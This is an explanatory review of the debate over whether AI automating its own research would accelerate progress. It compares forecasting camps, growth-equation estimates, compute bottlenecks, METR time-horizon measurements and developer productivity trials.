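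Newman then conceded in the comments that the argument from Amdahl's law rested mainly on a misreading of the milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman AI researcher as one that can do the best human researcher's whole job, including any part that would otherwise hold up the rest. Amdahl's law would therefore have little or nothing left to apply to once such a system exists. The definition can't show that the system will arrive soon, however, so the two sides still disagree about the gap between superhuman coding and superhuman research.

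Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that there is no gap, partly because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines. If there is a gap, they estimate that human researchers would need about four years to cross it without AI's help. They give a 30% chance that crossing it would take new scientific methods. Even then, they guess it would take years, not decades, because game-playing AI overcame similar barriers within about ten years. They estimate that the later stages would take 19 and 95 years of human work. With AI doing more and more of the research, their median forecast is that more than a century of this work would take about one year.

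The forecast is less confident than that summary suggests. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the forecasters' 80% interval for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100, assuming no growth in the computing power used for training. They therefore gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome much like a fizzle. They have since added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuition. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the forecast that December, predicts a smaller research speedup from AI before full automation. This brings the group somewhat closer to Amdahl's law for the early stages.

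A comment on Newman's essay suggests that the plateau side could argue better from scarce computing power than from the variety of research activities. Variety alone doesn't prevent enormous speed-ups. Pure mathematics also involves many different activities, yet we would expect it to advance more than a thousand times faster if the thousand best mathematicians each had a billion copies running at a thousand times normal speed. AI research, unlike pure mathematics, depends on experiments that use scarce computing power, and it isn't clear how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computers.

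### Work that keeps appearing

The Amdahl's law model treats the list of tasks as fixed. In the fourth model, which Toner and colleagues call the expanding pie, AI takes over some tasks and researchers then discover that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. The model assumes that people will keep finding such work faster than AI learns to do it. Unlike the Amdahl's law model, it allows for very rapid progress, with people still central to it.

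Newman argues that as companies try to improve AI at legal analysis, business planning and technical research, each field may need its own way of producing training data and judging results, probably with help from its own experts. This would add new jobs to AI research, some of which could be hard to automate.

But new work keeps people busy only if they are better at it than AI. An employee of a leading AI company told the CSET workshop about using internal AI tools to create around a thousand new training environments, the simulated tasks on which future models practise. That was far more than one person could have built alone. If building these environments counts as new work, AI was doing much of it almost at once.

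The joint essay in Asterisk by the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams describes when new tasks would stop protecting human jobs. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people do, just as well but faster and cheaper, including learning and adapting to new situations. By definition, such a system would be better than people at moving on to new tasks when the old ones were automated.

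### Inside the lab or outside it

The four models describe what happens within AI research, but the two camps also disagree about how much that research depends on the rest of the world. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts *AI 2027*, where a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with *AI as Normal Technology*, where progress depends on repeated feedback between research and real-world use.

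The AI Futures Project points out that the companies building AI are lightly regulated and very good at using it, so the slowness of hospitals and government offices need not delay the feedback loop. On this view, if the loop produced superintelligence, the companies could use it to overcome obstacles elsewhere, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to simplify their rules.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) treats the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and people's decisions to adopt those products as separate stages. Each stage has its own speed limits, and faster invention would not remove the limits on the later stages, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects on the economy and society to take decades.

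They also doubt that invention will speed up as much as the other camp expects. In passages that the AI Futures Project quotes, they say that AI researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas, and that the field neglected neural networks for decades. They cite a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Even a huge number of automated researchers might not help if they all pursued the same ideas.

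Toner and colleagues use *AI as Normal Technology* as their example of the plateau view, but the label fits only loosely. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they expect slow change because AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly, not because capabilities will stall. Much of their argument concerns what happens after a model is released, so a reader who takes them for plateau forecasters might mistakenly count every impressive new model as evidence against them.

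They predict that AI self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence. They argue that some of the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the technology, so improving its design can't remove them. One such bottleneck is real-world data, and their example is the self-driving car. The program AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars went through a similar cycle of practice and improvement for more than two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous.

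The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It concludes that the long delay came from AI's need for far more examples than a person, a weakness that better AI could overcome. The comparison does show that learning to drive doesn't inherently require twenty years of practice. But it overstates how quickly teenagers learn, because they start lessons with some sixteen years' experience of moving around in the world. Learning from fewer examples also helps less when each example is slow to produce, as with the long-term effects of a drug.

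*AI as Normal Technology* appeared before companies reported that AI was writing most of their code, and the camp's position on AI self-improvement has since shifted. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they hardly discussed self-improvement because their argument didn't depend on it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan list how to measure progress towards it as the first item on their new organisation's research agenda. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but still think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly it affects society.

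The title refers to a chart with two axes, one for how seriously people take AI's potential and the other for how seriously they take the bottlenecks to its effects. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both seriously. They criticise those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and also those who point to an obstacle without asking whether it could be reduced. If clinical trials would delay new medicines, for example, Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether drug testing could become faster. In terms of Amdahl's law, they treat the slow remainder as something people can shrink by reforming institutions, with or without better AI.

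### When is it fair to explain away a bad result?

Each side can use its assumptions to explain results that seem to favour the other. The acceleration side can attribute models' trouble with a mouse and keyboard to poor tools, and the plateau side can say that the tasks AI has mastered are unusually well specified. Either explanation might be true, but it is reasonable only if evidence other than the side's own forecast supports it.

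To test whether a model fails at a task because it has trouble using a mouse and keyboard, one could give it the same task in a different form. If it can book a flight when it receives a website's contents as text, but not when it has to find the buttons on a screen, the interface is probably the cause. If it fails both ways, better tools are unlikely to be enough. Anyone who blames the interface also needs to say by when better tools will fix the problem, since otherwise they can always point to the next set of tools.

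The *AI 2027* camp has accepted a loose limit of this kind. In the Asterisk essay, both camps said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. But the *AI 2027* camp thought such flaws would plausibly be gone within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected them to last much longer. This is a commitment, although nobody could hold the *AI 2027* camp to the later date until 2035.

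The plateau side's explanation is reasonable if its supporters can say which tasks are well specified before AI attempts them. Toner and colleagues describe the opposite, "messy" tasks, as having vague instructions, depending on a lot of context, involving other people or changing systems, or lacking a clear measure of success. If forecasters sorted tasks this way in advance and AI then improved much more slowly on the messy ones, that would be some evidence for the explanation. If they called choosing research directions messy until AI could do it, then reclassified it as well specified, no result could count against the explanation.

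Kapoor and colleagues believe that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such tests with better models, and their claim will look less plausible if reviewers start accepting the papers.

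Another result supports the idea that some research is much harder for AI, but not quite for the reason the plateau side usually gives. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. At best, the agents achieved only 15% of the human method's gains. Those gains are easy to measure, so the agents seem to have struggled to come up with the idea, not to tell whether it worked.

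Both explanations also require concessions that their proponents don't always acknowledge. Blaming poor tools means conceding that a capable model isn't useful until somebody builds the right software around it. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same point about the gap between AI methods and products. If AI can do only well-specified tasks, then it will probably take over any task that people learn to specify well, and companies have a strong incentive to turn messy tasks into well-specified ones.

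The hardest case is a bottleneck that nobody has encountered yet. Toner and colleagues point out that its absence so far could mean either that it doesn't exist or that AI hasn't reached it. The plateau side can't demonstrate a future bottleneck, and the acceleration side can't show in advance how AI will get past one. But evidence can still test their forecasts if the plateau side says roughly where it expects a bottleneck and why, and the acceleration side says how long it expects the delay to last.

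Narayanan and Kapoor advise readers not to become more sceptical of their view because of a new breakthrough. This is partly reasonable, since a better model is only weak evidence about how quickly hospitals or law firms will reorganise. It is stronger evidence about their separate 2025 claim that the field was nowhere close to AI self-improvement. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved. The Asterisk essay goes further and says that the normal-technology view will have failed or ceased to be useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade.

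### Assumptions that both camps now accept

Both camps expect the near future to look more like the Amdahl's law and expanding-pie models than the explosive one. In the Asterisk essay, they agree that until strong AGI exists, automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck, so total progress will speed up, but not dramatically. They also expect that people whose tasks are automated will usually be able to switch to others. The *AI 2027* camp adds that AI might stop behaving like a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI, especially if the last stretch is long.

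Neither side expects a sudden jump. Narayanan and Kapoor predict a gradual increase in the role of automation, and the AI Futures Project says that its model contains no discontinuities, only very steep growth. It compares this growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the one next to it. Evidence that automation has been gradual so far therefore doesn't favour either side.

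The two sides also agree that benchmark scores overstate how useful AI is in practice, but disagree about how much. Narayanan and Kapoor think a model could beat people at every problem in a software engineering test and still be unable to replace software engineers. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap, but treats some benchmarks, such as the research-engineering test RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating its own development. The same high score would therefore change its forecast much more than Narayanan and Kapoor's.

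The two sides' main remaining disagreement is about what it would take to develop strong AGI. *AI 2027* predicts that AI companies will build it largely by automating their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that it can't be developed in a lab, because it would need a long period of real-world feedback, which would limit the speed of progress however good AI became at research.

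## Can past data settle whether progress would speed up?

Economists have used past growth in research effort and software efficiency to estimate whether progress would speed up once AI did all AI research. Some estimates imply that it would speed up and others that it would slow down, and a small change to a model can reverse the result.

### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists developed to study innovation in the wider economy:

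dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software. If this year's methods need half as much computing power as last year's to reach the same performance, A has doubled. dA/dt is how fast A is growing, and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If λ is lower, the pace less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

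Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, E^λ / A^β. If the number of researchers stays fixed, each doubling of A divides this rate by 2^β, so progress slows. This matches experience in fields such as agriculture and computer chips, where it has taken more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress.

Full automation changes this because better software also increases the number of researchers. If AI systems become twice as efficient to run, the same computers can run twice as many of them. E is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort.

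Researchers can estimate the same ratio, r, from past data. When software quality grows at a steady rate, r is the number of times software quality doubles each time research effort doubles. If both have doubled every year, r is 1, and if software quality has doubled twice as often as research effort, r is 2.

The same equation is harder to apply when A measures how efficiently AI systems can be trained, because more efficient training produces more capable systems rather than more copies of them. To use it, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to these gains, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

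### Two outcomes from one equation

Chan and colleagues work through a case where λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements double training efficiency. The table compares this with a case where λ is 0.7 and β is 1.0, so r is 0.7 and each doubling takes about 23% longer than the one before.

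| Doubling of software quality | Months it takes if r = 1.39 | Total months | Months it takes if r = 0.7 | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 17 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 10.3 | 36 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 23.8 | 107 |

If r is 1.39, nine doublings take about 17 months and the pace rises tenfold, so a year's worth of progress at the original pace then takes about five weeks. If r is 0.7, nine doublings take almost nine years, and by the end software is improving at about 15% of its original rate. After the first two doublings, however, the two cases are only about two months apart, and an outside observer with imprecise measurements could easily confuse them.

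The equation becomes less believable as the acceleration continues. Taken literally, it implies that software quality becomes infinite less than two months after the pace has risen tenfold. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such models only on growth of a few percent a year, and that some problems must be solved one after another, however many researchers there are. From the third doubling onwards, software quality would also have to double in under three months, which is how long a large training run can take.

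### Estimating r from past research

The values of 1.40 and 1.01 are averages of estimates that Ho and Whitfill made for the research organisation Epoch AI in 2025. They studied research in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. They used the number of papers in each area to represent research effort, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of unique authors. Ho and Whitfill compared the growth in research effort with existing estimates of how quickly software had become more efficient.

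The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. Only the 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. The other two run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71. Someone who expected acceleration before seeing these results could reasonably become more confident, while someone who expected a slowdown could point out that two of the three intervals include values below 1.

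The individual exponents are less reliable than the ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace by 2.6, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating one another's work. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic but hope that the ratio is still reasonably accurate. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast depends on the difference between λ and β. If both exponents were half as large, r would still be 1.39, but the pace would take about 32 months instead of 17 to rise tenfold.

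Counting papers or authors is also a crude way to measure labour. Language models use residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the research behind these models. Counting all computer vision papers as well would include many irrelevant ones. Leaving out relevant work wouldn't matter if it had grown at the same rate as the counted work, but nobody knows whether it did. Ho and Whitfill also had only one average rate of software progress for each area, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

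Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't rely on papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's annual spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient to train each year. With computing power weighted at two thirds, based on its share of research spending, these figures imply an r of about 0.96, slightly below the threshold. But this method leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise the estimate.

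### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of computers?

All these calculations of acceleration assume that automated researchers would have enough computing power for their experiments. In an example from Ho and Whitfill, computing power counts for two thirds of research effort and labour for one third, and each can partly replace the other. Doubling the number of researchers without adding computers then raises research effort by only 26%, and the r that matters for acceleration is a third of the original estimate. This lowers the central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. Chan and colleagues' calculation of 17 months uses the original estimates, without this reduction. The same historical estimates can therefore support a forecast that progress would speed up or a forecast that it wouldn't, depending on how much a shortage of computing power would limit research.

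The size of the penalty depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. They can infer it from how companies respond to prices. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power and companies then use 2% more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, and enough automated researchers could make up for a fixed stock of computers. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the stock of computers caps research effort however many researchers there are.

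Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used two models of research and got opposite answers. The first combines labour with computing power and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The second combines labour with experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, and gives −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

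If the second answer is right, an explosion driven by software alone would require progress to accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

An invented example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, computing power becomes ten times cheaper, and the largest training runs grow a hundredfold. A company responds by using a hundred times as much computing power per researcher. That is a hundredfold change in use for a tenfold change in relative price, so the elasticity is 2. But a full-size experiment now needs a hundred times as much computing power at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times more. Despite the higher cost, the company still runs as many of these experiments per researcher as before. It hasn't replaced any of them with extra researchers, so by this measure the elasticity is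 0.

To choose between the two models, we would need to know whether small experiments show what will work in large systems. If they do, researchers need little computing power. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but other results may not hold in the largest ones. The answer could also change if automated researchers kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments, because they could then learn more and more from the same computers.

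The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always one third of the amount used for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments a company could run, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs. An incorrect ratio would matter little if the true one had stayed constant, but it may well have changed over ten years. Many of the wage figures came from job advertisements and salary websites, and the staff counts included people who did no research.

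Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways, and the first model always gave a much higher elasticity than the second. Using only DeepMind, which had the best wage data, they got 2.30 and −0.01. But when they changed how they calculated the price of computing power, the first estimate fell to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar to their main result, but it is slightly below 1, in the range where computing power becomes a bottleneck.

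Software progress could speed up dramatically even if computing power is a bottleneck. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, if labour and computing power are mild complements, with an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster, fitting a year's progress into 12 days. This speed-up is finite, but it would easily count as an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense. If the elasticity were near zero, extra researchers would barely help.

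### Software progress that depended on bigger computers

Computing power and research labour grew together over the period these estimates cover. Some of the progress researchers attribute to better software may have been possible only because computers were improving too. If so, past data make r look higher than it would be during an explosion driven by software alone, when the stock of computers would stay roughly fixed.

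Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without particular innovations. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested accounted for a gain of less than 10 times, and they estimated that other innovations contributed a further factor of less than 10.

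The biggest exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of training, from about 8 times the LSTM's efficiency at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. Extending the trend to the largest models of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. Gundlach and colleagues also calculated the gain from better balancing the size of a model against the amount of data it learns from. Together, these two changes accounted for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The benefit of both depended on computing power.

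The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, the numbers a model learns, so the results for large models are extrapolated. They also cover only the initial stage of training. Even so, the results are a serious problem for anyone who treats past software progress as if the stock of computers had stayed fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual way of measuring software progress is wrong for this reason, but they suggest another interpretation. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have ever more computing power. If the supply stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some academic labs already do. Automated researchers might do the same. On this interpretation, past progress reflects what researchers were looking for and is weak evidence of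 what they could have found with fixed computing power. Since computing power has grown throughout the period, the historical record can't show which interpretation is right.

### Can the other obstacles be overcome?

Chan and colleagues consider several obstacles besides computing power and conclude that an intelligence explosion is possible despite them. They can cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r for diminishing returns, but for the other obstacles they mostly argue that a workaround might exist.

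One obstacle to faster progress is a shortage of data. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the internet will no longer supply enough new data for AI to keep improving even at today's pace. In mathematics and coding, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. AI research shares some of this advantage, since an automated researcher can test a change and see whether it speeds up training.

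Some research tasks may also resist automation and hold up the rest. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Davidson and other economists showing that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. A single hard task therefore doesn't necessarily make an explosion impossible. But the result doesn't show that automation will be fast enough, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will remain hard or how much they will slow the others.

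Even when training runs are slow, developers can keep improving a model after its initial training, and more efficient methods could let them reach the same capability with less training. Chan and colleagues don't know how far either approach can go.

### The newest estimates

More recent models are designed to measure the feedback loop before AI has fully automated research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a single number for software quality hides an important distinction, because no number of first-year computer science students could replace a star researcher. His model therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power on tasks it has already mastered. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

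An explosion requires the returns on both capability and efficiency to be above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left for people hold up progress, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that allow for this uncertainty, an explosion occurs 49% of the time. The model leaves out possible shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so the 49% isn't an overall probability of an explosion.

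The rate at which efficiency improves affects the result more than anything else. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of about ten, so two forecasters who agree on the entire model could reach very different conclusions because they trust different measurements.

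Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in July 2026, conclude that the feedback loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI capability

They set the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and this makes the third quantity about 6.5. There is almost no direct evidence for the second quantity, so they calculate that it would have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

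To compare this with experience, Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, it would be about 4% per point.

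The threshold is as uncertain as the gain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year, but they list one estimate that it grows tenfold. Using that estimate in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, so a gain of 9% would be enough. Gundlach and colleagues' figure for small models, 1.5-fold a year, raises the threshold to about 42%. Faster growth in research inputs would also raise it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months.

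The paper calls this calibration "very rough". In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham describe it as a first draft and say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% figure is also an average since early 2025, and the effect has probably grown over that time. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the newest models could be closer to the threshold than the average suggests.

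## How does each side read the measurements of 2025 and 2026?

Most estimates of the feedback loop's strength rely on indirect data, such as counts of papers. Since early 2025, researchers have also measured AI research automation more directly, by giving models research tasks, timing developers who work with and without AI, and examining one company's internal records. Both sides can usually explain the results afterwards, so an explanation is more convincing if someone proposed it before the result was known.

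### METR's time horizons

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

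| When METR published the figure | Model | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best model at the time | about 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| March 2026 (corrected figure) | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 hours |

The last row comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses new and harder tasks and estimates that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the pace from 2019 through 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year.

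The horizon estimates are quite uncertain. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks to 228, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. METR (2026) also found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be biased if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, and outsiders don't have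 the data to check.

One noisy figure can easily change a forecaster's mind, as it did for Cotra, who works at METR. In January 2026 she predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40. After the result for Opus 4.6, she decided this was much too low. But the November figure was 27 hours, close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks by then and the companies have stronger models they haven't released.

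People who expect acceleration have relied heavily on this trend. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect horizons to grow even faster than exponentially, because a model that can plan and correct its mistakes well enough to finish a task of several weeks should also be able to finish one of several months. *AI 2027* built this expectation into its scenario in 2025, well before most of the data arrived.

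*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives the most detailed sceptical reading. Naam compares these forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks their own staff gave to AI. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives a horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026 at an 80% success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He concludes that real work is far messier than benchmark tasks.

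Naam's ratios probably overstate the gap. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, and two months later METR measured at most 27 hours at the easier standard of 50% success. METR's human times also come from people who are new to the task. An employee who already knows the code would finish sooner, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation did, and a constant difference of that kind wouldn't explain this.

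Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. Both readings need such a scale to say that AI is accelerating or hitting a wall. Going from one hour to two on METR's chart may be a larger or smaller improvement than going from ten to twenty, so a straight line on the chart doesn't show that capability itself is growing steadily.

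### Anthropic's figures on its own work

Two of Anthropic's published figures seem to measure automation directly. AI's share of the company's code was over 80% by May 2026, and the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August.

The first figure shows who writes the code, but not how much faster research goes. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, tried to work this out from another of Anthropic's figures. In the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa's simplest model is:

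increase in a researcher's output = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, they are 2.8 (√8) times as productive. This estimate hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If code is of little use without more thinking and planning, researchers would have moved most of their time away from coding, and AI must have made coding about 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code. They would then be 2.75 times as productive. If code can easily replace other work, they would be coding nearly all day, AI need only have made coding about 4 times faster, and they would be 3.1 times as productive.

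All these results assume that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's 2025 trial, which Kwa uses as a check, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. The gain falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 after adjusting for a middle value from that range and for AI helping less with the most important code. Researchers may also be producing code that is barely useful, or spending more time on coding because it has become fun. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree.

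A 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output would speed up the company's research by less than that, because research also needs computing power. Using a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa calculates that research overall would go 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would require about a 3.5-fold gain per researcher, which Kwa thought could happen within a year or so of July 2026.

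Anthropic's staff thought they had already passed that level in March 2026, when they reported a fourfold productivity gain in a company survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the survey but commits to radically shorter timelines if the gain is real. That commitment is unusually clear about which fact would change the forecast. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted one missing response as a negative one.

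Redwood Research also forecast that AI might about double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies by early 2027. If Kwa's estimate is roughly right, Anthropic reached that speedup by the middle of 2026. Redwood's author had predicted slower progress than Anthropic expected, so this result should move people who shared his forecast towards the acceleration view.

The 26% figure is harder to interpret because the start and end points fit many curves. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from the figure that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. A straight line through the two points reaches 100% around November 2027. If the odds of AI completing a piece of work keep growing at the same rate instead, the share passes 90% as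 early as January 2027. It could also level off at 40%, as the plateau side's account from the CSET workshop suggests it would if AI has been doing the easily specified work first.

The share is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times faster. AI does help with the rest, so the true gain is probably larger, but the share isn't enough to calculate it. Naam mainly responds that Anthropic has released too little data. He mostly leaves the company out of his comparison because it hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

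### How much more do developers get done?

One reason to consider surveys weak evidence of productivity is a trial METR ran between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

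METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks now took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more). The newly recruited developers' tasks took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect.

By then AI had become more useful, and its usefulness was harder to measure in this way because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which METR didn't allow AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. AI was likely to help most with the people and tasks that were missing, so METR thinks its estimates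 are too low and the trial is only very weak evidence of how much productivity had grown.

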